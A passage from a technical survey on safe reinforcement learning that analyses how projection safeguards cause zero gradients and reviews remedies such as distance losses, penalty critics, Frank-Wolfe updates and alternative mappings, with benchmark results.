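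A single state with zero gradient rarely traps a real policy, because the same network parameters determine the actions in many states, and updates from states where the proposal is safe may also shift the proposal in this one. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) describes its discussion of the problem as the first for learners with constrained actions. Lin, Hung and colleagues expect training to be slow when the gradient is zero in a large part of the state space, because most samples then contribute nothing to the policy's updates. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's proposals are likely to be far outside the permitted set. In their toy example, actions must not be negative, so projection turns every negative output into zero. This is the same function as a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, which passes back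 no gradient while its input is negative.

### The normal cone

With several motors, the flat region has a direction. Let $b$ be a point on the boundary of a convex safe action set. The *normal cone* at $b$ is the set of directions

$$N(b) = \{n : n^\top(\tilde a - b) \le 0 \ \text{ for every safe action } \tilde a\}.$$

These are the directions $n$ along which no safe action lies further than $b$. The closest safe action to any proposal $b + \zeta n$ with $\zeta > 0$ is $b$, so projection maps all unsafe proposals in the cone to $b$.

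For example, a machine might have two motors that each take commands from −1 to 1. The possible actions form a square, and the safe ones form a smaller square in the middle, with both commands between −0.5 and 0.5. At the point (0.5, 0.2), on the right edge of the small square, the normal cone is a single ray pointing right. The proposals (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2) both lie on this ray, so projection turns both into (0.5, 0.2). At the top right corner, the normal cone is a quarter-plane containing every direction between right and up. Projection turns every proposal with both commands above 0.5, such as (0.6, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.55), into (0.5, 0.5).

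The small square covers a quarter of all possible actions. The strips beside its four sides cover half, and the regions beyond its corners cover the remaining quarter. If an untrained policy proposes every action with equal probability, projection moves a quarter of its proposals to the square's four corner points. More motors make the problem worse. With six motors and the same limits on each, about 98% of random proposals are unsafe, and projection sets three of the six commands to a limit on average.

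### A critic with no slope

In a safeguarded environment, the critic rates proposals. Two proposals that projection sends to the same point $b$ have the same chances of every reward and every next state. The value of a proposal is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so it must be the same for both:

$$q(s,\, b + \zeta n) = q(s, b) \quad \text{for every } \zeta > 0.$$

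The slope of a perfect critic along $n$ is therefore zero, however long the task lasts. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

Projection leaves the rest of the critic's slope intact. At the proposal (0.9, 0.2), the slope can still show whether to increase the second motor's command, because changes to that command still reach the machine. Beyond a corner, the critic is flat in every direction.

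### A Jacobian that loses a direction

In a safeguarded policy, the critic rates executed actions, so its slope need not be flat. But the gradient has to pass through the projection on its way to the network, which multiplies the slope by the matrix $M$ from the corrected gradient of Gros and colleagues. This matrix, the projection's *Jacobian*, shows how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. It is easiest to derive when the safe set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let the safe actions be those with $n^\top b \le k$, where $n$ has length 1. An unsafe proposal exceeds the limit by $n^\top a - k$, and the shortest way back is straight against $n$:

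$$\tilde a = a - (n^\top a - k)\,n.$$

If the proposal changes by a small amount $\delta$, the executed action changes by $\delta - (n^\top\delta)\,n$, so

$$M = I - n n^\top.$$

A change along $n$ gives $n - n = 0$, so it has no effect on the executed action, while a change at right angles to $n$ passes through in full. For an action with $d$ components, $M$ has rank $d-1$ because it removes only one direction.

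For the earlier machine whose two commands may add up to at most 1, $n$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and

$$M = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the matrix that turned the slope (1, 10) into (−4.5, 4.5). With one motor, $M$ is zero. In the one-dimensional example, the critic's slope at the executed action 0.5 is −0.6, which correctly shows that a lower action would be better. But the update multiplies that slope by zero, so a more accurate critic would make no difference. Researchers call this the *zero-gradient problem*.

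At a corner, several limits apply at once. If their directions form the rows of a matrix $A$, and none of these directions is a combination of the others, then

$$M = I - A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} A.$$

Each active limit removes one more direction, so none remains at the corner of the small square. Suppose the value of an action there is $-(x-0.8)^2 - (y-0.1)^2$, so that the best safe action is (0.5, 0.1). A policy that proposes (0.9, 0.4) executes (0.5, 0.4), where the critic's slope is (0.6, −0.6). The projection removes the first component and keeps the second, so the executed action moves down the side of the square until it reaches the best safe action. A policy that proposes (0.9, 0.9) executes the corner, (0.5, 0.5). The critic's slope there is (0.6, −0.8), so reducing the second motor's action would increase the value, but $M$ is zero and the policy doesn't change. Aliasing was harmless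 in the first case but stopped learning in the second, even though the task and the safe set were the same.

When the boundary of the safe set is curved, projection also shrinks the differences between actions that it doesn't remove. Gros and colleagues derive a general formula that includes a term for curvature. By this formula, for a round safe set of radius 0.5 and a proposed action at distance 1 from its centre, projection removes small differences in the outward direction and halves those in the sideways direction.

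In experiments by Walter and colleagues, this loss of gradient affects the learner directly, because their algorithm passes gradients from a simulator back through the safeguard. Two of ten pendulum runs never converged with plain projection, compared with one of ten without a safeguard and none with the ray mask. They attribute the increase to the complete loss of gradient in a task with one motor, but a difference of one run is very weak evidence. The quadrotor results are clearer. The average return was −157 without a safeguard, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection, and some runs with an unmodified safeguard learned very slowly or stalled. With an extra term in the policy's loss function, projection performed roughly as well as training without a safeguard.

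### What the two arrangements have in common

Markgraf and colleagues prove two equivalence results. The first is that the best attainable return from each state is the same in both arrangements. The proof requires every state to have at least one safe action, and the safeguard to always return the same action for the same proposal, as projection onto a convex set does. Every safe action must also be the result of some proposal. Projection meets this condition because it leaves safe proposals unchanged.

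In both arrangements, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a next state. The boundary between learner and world comes after the proposal in the safeguarded environment and after the executed action in the safeguarded policy. Moving this boundary doesn't change what the machine does, so the same returns are possible in both arrangements.

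This fits the theorem of Oh and colleagues that a perfect safeguard doesn't lower the best safe return. Neither result shows that a learner will achieve that return. In the one-dimensional example, the best executed action is 0.2 in both arrangements, but a learner that starts at 0.9 and follows exact slopes gets stuck in both.

The second result concerns stochastic policies that use *generalized advantage estimation*. This method estimates an action's advantage from the rewards that followed and from a critic $v(s)$ that rates states:

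$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses one reward and the critic's rating of the next state. Higher values give more weight to later rewards.

The formula contains no action, so it is the same whether a learner treats the proposed action or the executed one as its own. Both kinds of learner also use the score of the proposed action, which Gros and colleagues showed to be correct under projection. If one learner of each kind starts with the same parameters, settings and random draws, their first updates are therefore identical. They then collect the same data, so every later update is identical too. A2C works this way, and its two versions gave exactly the same results in tests by Markgraf and colleagues.

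The result applies to algorithms that follow the policy gradient directly and use a critic that evaluates states. Markgraf and colleagues left PPO and SAC out of their formal analysis. The same reasoning seems to extend to PPO if it calculates its probability ratios from proposed actions, but not to SAC, whose critic evaluates actions.

Identical updates can be equally poor. A stochastic policy can escape the flat stretch because it sometimes proposes actions outside that stretch, but this becomes less likely as the policy settles on a narrow range of actions. Suppose a stochastic policy in the one-dimensional task proposes 0.9 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about one proposal in 44 falls below 0.5, earns a higher reward than the others and lowers the average. The other proposals all earn −0.09, so their effects on the average cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only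 about one proposal in 30,000 falls below 0.5.

### Why a worse critic can help

Deterministic policies, as in TD3, follow the slope of a critic that rates actions. Here the two arrangements differ, but only because real critics are imperfect. Let $q_E$ be the critic for proposals in the safeguarded environment and $q_P$ the critic for executed actions in the safeguarded policy. If both are exact for the same behaviour, then $q_E(s,a) = q_P(s,\phi(s,a))$, where $\phi$ is the projection. The chain rule then gives

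$$\nabla_a\, q_E(s,a) = M(s)\,\nabla_{\tilde a}\, q_P(s,\tilde a).$$

The learner updates its policy using the left-hand side in the safeguarded-environment approach and the right-hand side in the safeguarded-policy approach. With exact critics, both learners would therefore make the same updates and lose gradient information in the same directions.

In practice, the learner in the safeguarded environment has to learn the projection's effect from data. The true value has a kink at the edge of the safe set, where the slope changes from −0.6 to zero. A neural network tends to round off this kink, so part of the slope from inside the safe set extends into the flat region. The critic is wrong there, but the erroneous slope points back towards better actions. A safeguarded policy doesn't have this helpful error, because the software calculates $M$ exactly. The exact calculation also has an advantage,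 because the slope along the boundary doesn't depend on how well a network has learned the projection.

Averaging the true value over nearby proposals, weighted by a bell curve, gives a rough model of this rounding. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope in the example is about −0.11 at a proposal of 0.6 and −0.01 at 0.9. Both slopes would push the policy back toward the safe set, but the slope fades quickly with distance from that set. At 0.9, raising the standard deviation to 0.4 strengthens the slope to −0.03, but raising it to 0.6 gives +0.03, which would push the policy further out. The average then includes very poor actions near −1, so moving away from them raises it.

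A network's errors don't have to resemble an average. Where the true slope is zero, any error in the critic sets the direction of the update, which may be outwards. If the critic becomes more accurate with training, the helpful slope should also gradually disappear. An imperfect critic therefore gives the safeguarded environment a chance of escape that the safeguarded policy lacks, but a designer can't rely on it.

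Markgraf and colleagues support this point by citing *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), which studies learning with simulators that supply exact gradients. In one example, a learner throws a ball to set a pivoting bar spinning. A throw that misses leaves the bar still, and so does a slightly different miss. If the learner adds random noise to its throws, some of them hit, and the average result shows which way to adjust. The noise smooths the objective much as an imprecise critic smooths the value of a proposal.

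Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the loss for a single state of a quadrotor. They trained critics on random actions, then updated a deterministic policy with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the critic. Without a safeguard, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the safeguard, it settled on an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe action. It also made no progress towards the interior, so smoothing did not prevent the failure when the critic was trained this thoroughly on one state.

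They repeated this for a navigation task in which the best action is unsafe because an obstacle blocks the direct route. This time, the action proposed in the safeguarded environment ended up outside the safe set, directly out from the best safe action, so projection mapped it to that action. The safeguarded policy, however, got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

### Whether replacement and masking lose the same information

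Replacement loses more information than projection. Its substitute action doesn't depend on the proposed action, so all unsafe proposals in a given state have the same value. With projection, the value can still vary as the proposal changes in directions along the boundary.

But replacement also creates a jump in value at the edge of the safe set. In the one-dimensional task, a proposal just inside the edge earns about −0.09. A proposal just outside earns −1.44 if a backup controller always executes −1, or −0.39 on average if a random safe action replaces it. The table compares the forms for a proposal of 0.9. The last column gives the slope for a stochastic policy with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2, with proposals beyond the action limits set to the nearest limit.

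| Form | Executed action | Expected reward | Slope at 0.9 | Slope with random proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | anything from −1 to 0.5 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Replacement by −1 | −1 | −1.44 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Ray mask | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.15 |

A deterministic learner with an exact critic gets no direction in which to change its action from projection or from either kind of replacement. Random replacement gives a stochastic learner a signal about nine times as strong as projection does, because the learner's occasional safe proposals then do far better than its unsafe ones. Replacement thus works like a penalty on unsafe proposals, although the reward is unchanged. This may be one reason, besides the push back from the edge, why replacement needed fewer corrections than projection in the quadrotor tests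 by Krasowski and colleagues.

The jump can also encourage unsafe proposals. If the backup controller happened to execute 0.2, every unsafe proposal would earn the best possible reward, and the policy would learn to rely on the safeguard.

How much a learner benefits from the jump depends on how it estimates the gradient. PPO and A2C compare the results of sampled actions, so their estimates include the difference between the two sides. A learner that averages exact slopes misses this difference, because the slope is zero on the unsafe side and the jump has no slope. For replacement by −1, averaging exact slopes gives −0.01, but the true value is −0.37. Suh and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate can be biased when the objective has jumps. For a single step from 0 to 1, every sampled slope is zero, so the spread of the samples gives no sign that the estimate is wrong.

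In practice, this bias may matter less than random variation in the estimates. In a follow-up on robot control with differentiable simulators, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) got strong results by controlling the variation without trying to detect jumps, though they did not study safeguards.

Masks avoid the problem to different degrees. Walter and colleagues prove that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank almost everywhere, so the mask doesn't remove any direction from the gradient, but it shrinks the slope towards the centre. If the safe set and the action space are balls with the same centre, the slope is multiplied by the safe set's radius divided by the action space's radius. In the one-dimensional example this factor is 0.6, which leaves a useful slope. When only a very small part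 of the action space is safe, very little of the slope remains.

Walter and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage hurt PPO on the task of managing a building's battery and heat pump, where PPO did far worse with the ray mask than with projection. SAC did far better with the ray mask there, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much. They also tried a curved version of the mask that moves safe actions less and squeezes unsafe ones close to the boundary. At a proposal of 0.9 in the example, its factor would be only about 0.18. The curved mask never removes a direction entirely, but it led to clearly worse policies than projection on the balancing tasks, so a very small slope can evidently be almost as bad as none.

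Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) tested two related mappings in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. The first, alpha-projection, leaves safe actions unchanged and moves an unsafe one towards the centre until it reaches the safe set. It still maps all unsafe actions on the same ray from the centre to the same safe action, so with one motor it is no better than ordinary projection. At corners, it preserves more of the differences between unsafe actions. In the two-motor example, (0.9, 0.6) becomes (0.5, 0.33) and (0.6, 0.9) becomes (0.33, 0.5), while ordinary projection sends both to (0.5, 0.5).

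The second mapping, radial squashing, compresses all actions towards the centre, and its gradient never vanishes. Having a gradient everywhere did not always help. On one task, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target under a torque limit that depended on the arm's position. With TD3, radial squashing earned 17.8 points and projection in the environment earned 16.0, a gap within the variation between runs. With SAC, radial squashing earned −2.3 and projection 18.2. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain why radial squashing failed with SAC.

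The generator mask also causes aliasing, because it has surplus outputs and several combinations of them produce the same action. This doesn't cause a zero gradient as long as the generators span every direction, because some change in the outputs can then move the executed action in any direction that raises the critic's value estimate. The distributional mask avoids aliasing because the policy samples only safe actions.

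## Passing gradients through the safeguard

To train a safeguarded policy, the software has to calculate the projection's Jacobian, $M$. For a single flat limit, this takes one line of algebra. But a working safeguard may have dozens of limits that change with the state, and a numerical solver finds the closest safe action step by step, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Action aliasing also removes some directions from the derivative. Most research on these layers therefore looks at how to supplement or replace the derivative.

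### The projection as a network layer

Every layer of a neural network needs a forward rule, which turns its input into an output, and a backward rule, which turns the slope at the output into a slope at the input. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, set out both rules for a projection. Let the safe actions be those with $Gb \le h$, with one row of $G$ and one entry of $h$ for each limit. Going forward, a solver finds the safe action $\tilde a$ closest to the proposal $a$. This solution satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of any problem of this type:

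$$\tilde a - a + G^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(G_i \tilde a - h_i) = 0 \ \text{ for each limit } i.$$

The number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how hard limit $i$ pushes on the action. These pushes add up to the correction (first equation), and a limit pushes only if the executed action is exactly at that limit (second equation).

Going backward, the software asks how the solution moves if the proposal changes by a small amount $da$. Differentiating the conditions gives

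$$d\tilde a - da + G^\top d\lambda = 0, \qquad G_i\, d\tilde a = 0 \ \text{ for each limit that pushes},$$

with $d\lambda_i = 0$ for the others. These are ordinary linear equations for $d\tilde a$. For the machine whose two commands may add up to at most 1, they give the same matrix $M$ as before, but the procedure works with any number of limits. It needs only the final solution, so the computer doesn't have to store the solver's intermediate steps.

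### OptLayer

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, built an early layer of this kind for an industrial arm with six joints. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, its surroundings or itself. At each step the policy proposed a change in the joint angles, and the layer found the closest change that satisfied 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits. With $d$ for the distance to an obstacle, each collision limit has the form

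$$\dot d \ge -\xi\,\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}.$$

The constraint applies once the arm is within $d_{\max}$ of the obstacle. The arm's maximum approach speed then falls with distance, reaching zero at $d_{\min}$, and if the arm is closer than $d_{\min}$, it must retreat. The layer solves the projection with ten iterations of a standard method, using operations that a neural network library can differentiate.

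In simulation, Pham and colleagues compared four ways of training with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that preceded PPO. The table shows how long each took to reach an average reward of 700.

| Training | Episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Safeguard, learning from proposed actions | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Safeguard, learning from executed actions | never reached | – |
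| Safeguard, learning from both, with a penalty on unsafe proposals | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

All three learners with the layer avoided collisions throughout. The third learner's failure is consistent with the bias that executed actions cause in on-policy learning. The fourth learner's success is harder to interpret, because Pham and colleagues did not test the penalty on its own. In the later comparison by Krasowski and colleagues, adding the executed actions made PPO worse, so the success may be due mostly to the penalty. In a simplified version of the task, a real arm ran for six hours with a cake as the obstacle and never touched it.

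Researchers often cite OptLayer as the model for training a policy through its projection, but none of these four learners used the layer's gradient. Pham and colleagues left that for future work. Lin and colleagues later tried it with DDPG on a task of distributing bicycles among five stations, and the policy learned almost nothing. The gradient was never zero at the layer's output, but in most updates it was close to zero at the layer's input.

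### A loss on the distance to the safe action

Chen and colleagues restore the missing direction by adding the squared size of the correction to the quantity that the policy minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q(s,\tilde a) + c\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

The weight $c$ sets the strength of the second term, the *distance loss*. For projection onto a convex set, the policy's output then moves in the direction

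$$M\,\nabla_{\tilde a} q(s,\tilde a) - 2c\,(a-\tilde a).$$

The first part moves the executed action along the boundary, and the second pulls the proposal straight back towards the safe set. The two are at right angles because $M$ removes exactly the directions in which the projection moved the action. The distance loss therefore doesn't compete with the task within a single state, though it can through updates for other states.

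The pull shrinks to zero at the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, where actions up to 0.5 are safe and the best action is 0.2, the pull is $0.8c$ for a proposal of 0.9, $0.2c$ at 0.6 and zero at 0.5. The proposal slowly approaches 0.5 from outside, where $M$ is zero and the critic's slope has no effect, and nothing in the loss itself moves it inside. In practice it may still cross the boundary, because many optimisers have momentum and updates for other states also move this proposal. Once it is inside, the critic's slope takes effect.

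This does no harm if the best safe action is on the boundary, and Chen and colleagues argue that in energy systems it usually is. Leaving a building's heating off costs the least, so the best permitted policy keeps the rooms as cool as the comfort rule allows. Chen and colleagues recommend the distance loss unless the designer is certain that the limits will always restrict the best action.

The method was tested on a simulated campus building, where a PPO policy set the temperature of the heating water every 15 minutes. Over a three-hour horizon, the projection kept the predicted room temperature between 21.9 and 25.5 °C during occupied hours. After a month of training, the controller held the rooms near the lower limit. Over five seeds, it used about 8% less heating than a controller with the same projection but no gradients through it. The spread between runs was about 6% for each controller,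 so this is moderate evidence that the gradients helped. The building test also didn't include a version with the layer but without the distance loss, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. On very cold mornings, the rooms still fell below the limit because three hours of full heating were not enough to warm them.

### A critic for future corrections

Markgraf and colleagues propose a remedy that can pull the policy further in. They train a second critic, the *penalty critic*, to estimate the discounted sum of all later corrections. It rates proposed actions, and its training target is

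$$y = w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2 + \gamma\, q_{\text{pen}}(s',a'),$$

where $w$ is a weight and $a'$ the next proposal. The policy follows the difference between the two critics' slopes:

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_w\pi_w(s)\,\big(M(s)\,\nabla_{\tilde a} q(s,\tilde a) - \nabla_a q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

(In $\nabla_w$, $w$ stands for the policy's parameters.) The penalty critic's slope doesn't pass through the projection, so $M$ cannot cancel it.

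The car example shows why the pull can continue inside the safe set. At 42 metres and 20 m/s, coasting and braking at 2.5 m/s² are both safe, so the distance loss is zero for both. Suppose the policy proposes +2 m/s² at the next step. If the car coasted, only full braking at 5 m/s² is safe, so the correction is 7 m/s². If it braked, the safeguard can allow −2.4 m/s², so the correction is about 4.4 m/s². With $w = 1$, the squared corrections are 49 and about 20, so the penalty critic favours braking at the first step.

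The penalty critic's advantage over the distance loss therefore depends on later steps. In a one-step task, an exact penalty critic would equal the distance loss and stop pushing the policy in the same place. A neural network critic might still push it slightly further, because it tends to smooth out the point where the penalty reaches zero.

The penalty critic has the same effect on a safeguarded policy as a correction penalty in the reward has in a safeguarded environment. Both pull the controller towards the interior of the safe set, which makes it worse if the best route runs along the edge.

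### Aiming at a safe target

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection altogether. Their method is named after Frank and Wolfe, whose 1956 algorithm optimises a function within a convex set. For each state in a batch it takes four steps:

1. Project the policy's output to get the safe action $\tilde a$.
2. Find the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's slope, $\bar c = \arg\max_{b\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} b^\top \nabla_{\tilde a}q(s,\tilde a)$.
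3. Go a small part of the way there, to the target $a_{\text{ref}} = \tilde a + \alpha(\bar c-\tilde a)$.
4. Change the network so that its output moves towards the target, by reducing $\lVert \pi_w(s)-a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$.

The target lies on the line segment between two safe actions, so it is also safe if the safe set is convex. In the one-dimensional example, the safeguard changes a proposal of 0.9 to 0.5. The critic's slope at 0.5 is negative and the lowest safe action is −1, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the target is 0.35. The policy's output then moves towards a point inside the safe set, past 0.5, where the distance loss would leave it.

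The method also works at corners. In the two-motor example where the policy got stuck at (0.5, 0.5), the critic's slope was (0.6, −0.8). The furthest safe action in that direction is (0.5, −0.5), so the target is (0.5, 0.4), a step down the side of the square towards the best safe action.

The size of the step depends on the slope's direction but not its steepness, so a fixed $\alpha$ can overshoot when the policy is near the best action. For a policy stored as a table, Lin and colleagues shrink the step as the possible gain shrinks. They prove that the policy then never gets worse and approaches a point where no small safe change would improve it. The proof assumes exact values and doesn't cover neural networks.

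In their experiments, with five seeds each, the method did far better than DDPG with projection. On HalfCheetah, a simulated half-body that runs on two legs, with a limit on total power, it scored 6,513 points, compared with 2,747 for DDPG with projection and 1,399 for OptLayer. On the task of routing data through a network, it scored 13,771, compared with 1,514 for DDPG with projection and 1,668 for OptLayer. But the comparison with DDPG with projection favored the new method, because that baseline trained its critic on executed actions and then used the critic's slope at unsafe proposals, where the critic had no data.

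### Moving actions along rays

Another approach is to replace closest-point projection with alpha-projection or radial squashing. Let $c$ now be a point inside the safe set and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)$ the distance from $c$ to the edge of the set in the direction of $a$. The formula for alpha-projection is

$$\tilde a = c + \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lVert a-c\rVert}\right\}(a-c).$$

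Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduced, uses a smooth function instead of the cut-off:

$$\tilde a = c + \lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert a-c\rVert}{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}\right)\frac{a-c}{\lVert a-c\rVert}.$$

The function $\tanh$ rises steadily from 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. In the one-dimensional example the centre is −0.25, and radial squashing turns a proposal of 0.9 into 0.43. Near 0.9, a small change in the proposal changes the resulting action by 17% as much. The mapping also turns a safe proposal of 0.2 into 0.15, and the action approaches the boundary only as the network's output grows without limit.

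The choice of mapping also determines which algorithms can use it. SAC rewards a policy for staying random, so it needs the probability density of the executed action. For a smooth one-to-one mapping, this is the density of the proposal divided by the mapping's stretching factor, the determinant of its Jacobian. This formula applies directly to radial squashing. Alpha-projection concentrates probability on the boundary, so Kasaura and colleagues add a separate density there. Closest-point projection can map a whole region to one corner, and they think combining it with SAC is probably infeasible. SAC can still learn if the safeguard is treated as part of the environment, because it then needs only the density of its own proposals.

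### A strong showing for the simple baseline

Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms, nine based on TD3 and four on SAC. They tested them on four simulated robots: an arm with two joints, a one-legged hopper with three motors, and a walker and HalfCheetah with six motors each. They used 12 limits on torque or power and one setting without an added limit. They ran each combination with ten seeds, training for 300,000 steps on the arm and a million on the other robots.

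The table gives average rewards for one setting per robot. "In the environment" stands for a safeguarded environment.

| Method | Arm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic trained on executed actions, projection ignored in the policy update | 0.4 | 6,062 | 987 | 856 |
| TD3, projection in the environment | 16.0 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 3,959 |
| The same with a penalty | 18.5 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
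| TD3, Frank-Wolfe | 18.0 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |
| TD3, alpha-projection | 18.3 | 9,165 | 3,260 | 3,377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 17.8 | 8,736 | 3,251 | 3,467 |
| SAC, projection in the environment | 18.2 | 9,448 | 3,257 | 3,828 |
| The same with a penalty | 18.5 | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,127 |

The first row shows the type of baseline that Lin and colleagues used, which failed in three of these four settings. Treating the projection as part of the environment is about as simple, but it trains the critic on the proposed actions, where the policy update uses the critic's gradient. With this change, the baseline did about as well as the specialised methods. On HalfCheetah, with Lin and colleagues' power limit, it clearly beat the Frank-Wolfe method, which came first or nearly first in most settings on the arm but not on the larger robots.

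Differentiable projection is missing from the table because it took too long to train on the larger robots at the usual batch size, and the software could not express some of the limits. Kasaura and colleagues therefore repeated three settings with batches of 16. On HalfCheetah, differentiable projection scored 7,053 and projection in the environment scored 5,826. On the walker, projection in the environment scored higher, 3,409 to 2,837, and on the hopper the two scored about the same. Adding a penalty to each method reduced the gap on HalfCheetah to about one standard error. These results give little evidence that an exact gradient through the projection is worth the extra training time.

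Some details of the benchmark may favour the baseline. Kasaura and colleagues squeezed each proposed command into its normal range before the projection, so the policy could not drift far into the region where the critic is flat. They also scored each run by its best controller rather than its last, so a policy that learned well and later collapsed would still score well. The limits concern what the motors may do now, and they don't tighten as the robot approaches an accident, as the car's limits do near the wall.

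### Four tasks with state-dependent safe sets

Markgraf and colleagues tested tasks of this second kind. The first two were balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor, where the safe set surrounds the state the controller is trying to reach. In the third, the controller ran a battery and a heat pump to keep a house near a set temperature at low cost. In the fourth, a point had to navigate to a goal past three obstacles, with at least one between the start and the goal. They trained TD3 and A2C seven times for each setting, tested every trained controller on ten seeds, and tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for each remedy.

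These are the average returns for TD3, where closer to zero is better. For each remedy, the table shows the weight that gave the best return.

| | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −16.1 | −34.2 |
| Safeguarded environment with penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −18.7 | −32.7 |
| Safeguarded policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −26.5 | −51.3 |
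| Safeguarded policy with distance loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −13.6 | −26.1 |
| Safeguarded policy with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −12.6 | −31.0 |

Without a remedy, the safeguarded policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, because several runs failed to converge. On the quadrotor, the safeguard made about 200 corrections per episode, with so little variation that it must have been correcting practically every step. The safeguarded environment had no such convergence problems, which supports the idea that the policy can leave the flat region when the critic is imprecise, but not when $M$ is calculated exactly.

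Both remedies improved the safeguarded policy on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of the two matched or beat the penalised environment on each task. This comparison uses the better of two remedies for the safeguarded policy but only one for the penalised environment, so it somewhat overstates what a designer could expect from choosing a method in advance. The returns also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the navigation task for most methods.

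The differences between the remedies fit the theory. The penalty critic did better on the three tasks where good behaviour often lies inside the safe set, though only slightly better on the pendulum and the energy task. On the quadrotor, with a weight of 2, the safeguard still made 193 corrections per episode under the distance loss but 135 under the penalty critic, as one would expect if the distance loss leaves the policy at the edge of the safe set. The distance loss did better on the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles. It was also less sensitive to its weight there, with returns between −26 and −29, compared with −31 to −42 for the penalty critic.

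The remedies had more mixed results with A2C, where the plain safeguarded policy and the plain safeguarded environment are the same learner. The distance loss, which Markgraf and colleagues apply to the policy's average action, raised the pendulum's return from −177 to between −7 and −8 at every weight, while the best reward penalty reached only −25. On the quadrotor the penalty did better, with a return of −50, compared with −59 for the distance loss and −66 for plain A2C. On the navigation task, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of remedy. Every remedy lowered A2C's return there, and plain A2C earned −19.5, the best average of any method tested on that task with either algorithm.

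### Computing time and analytic gradients

Training in a safeguarded environment requires solving one projection per step of the machine. Training a safeguarded policy also requires solving and differentiating one for every stored state in each training batch. With TD3, training the safeguarded policy took 3.6 times as long as training in the safeguarded environment on the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and the energy task. The remedies added little to the training time. The increase was smallest for navigation because its projection only has to place a point inside a set, while the other tasks require fitting a whole set of possible next states inside another set. The extra computation applies only to training, since a finished controller needs one projection per step in either case.

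Markgraf and colleagues expect newer software to narrow the gap. They point to Pinet, a projection layer by Grontas and colleagues (2026), and to work by Frey and colleagues (2025) on differentiating predictive controllers with nonlinear models. Their own experiments used a general-purpose package instead, so we don't yet know how much time either would save on such tasks. For some large systems, the projection also splits into smaller ones that a computer can solve in parallel.

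For one type of learning, differentiating the safeguard is a necessity. Walter and colleagues train with simulators that supply the exact slope of the reward $r$, which depends on the action both directly and through the next state $s'$:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde a} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial s'}{\partial \tilde a}\right)\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a}.$$

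The last factor is the safeguard's Jacobian. If the software cannot calculate it, no gradient reaches the policy. The algorithm, short-horizon actor-critic, computes gradients through a limited number of simulated steps and uses a critic to estimate the return from later steps, because gradients carried through long simulations tend to explode or vanish.

In the quadrotor test by Walter and colleagues, the extra term that made projection work was the distance loss of Chen and colleagues. For the ray mask, Walter and colleagues also tried replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if the mask had left the action unchanged. This saves computation and passes the gradient on at full strength. They note that the gradient points in the right direction if the best action is safe, but that otherwise the policy can settle on the wrong point of the safe set's boundary.

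Even in training without a safeguard, the benefit of exact gradients depends on the task. Short-horizon actor-critic found the best policies for the pendulum and the quadrotor, and it was the only algorithm that balanced the quadrotor consistently. On the energy task it did much worse than PPO, probably because random changes in the surroundings made the simulator's gradients unreliable.

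## Penalizing corrections in the reward

In a safeguarded environment, projection removes slope from the critic because unsafe proposals with the same executed action earn the same reward. A correction penalty can restore that slope by giving those proposals different rewards. The designer can add the penalty without changing the learning algorithm.

### Constant, distance and squared penalties

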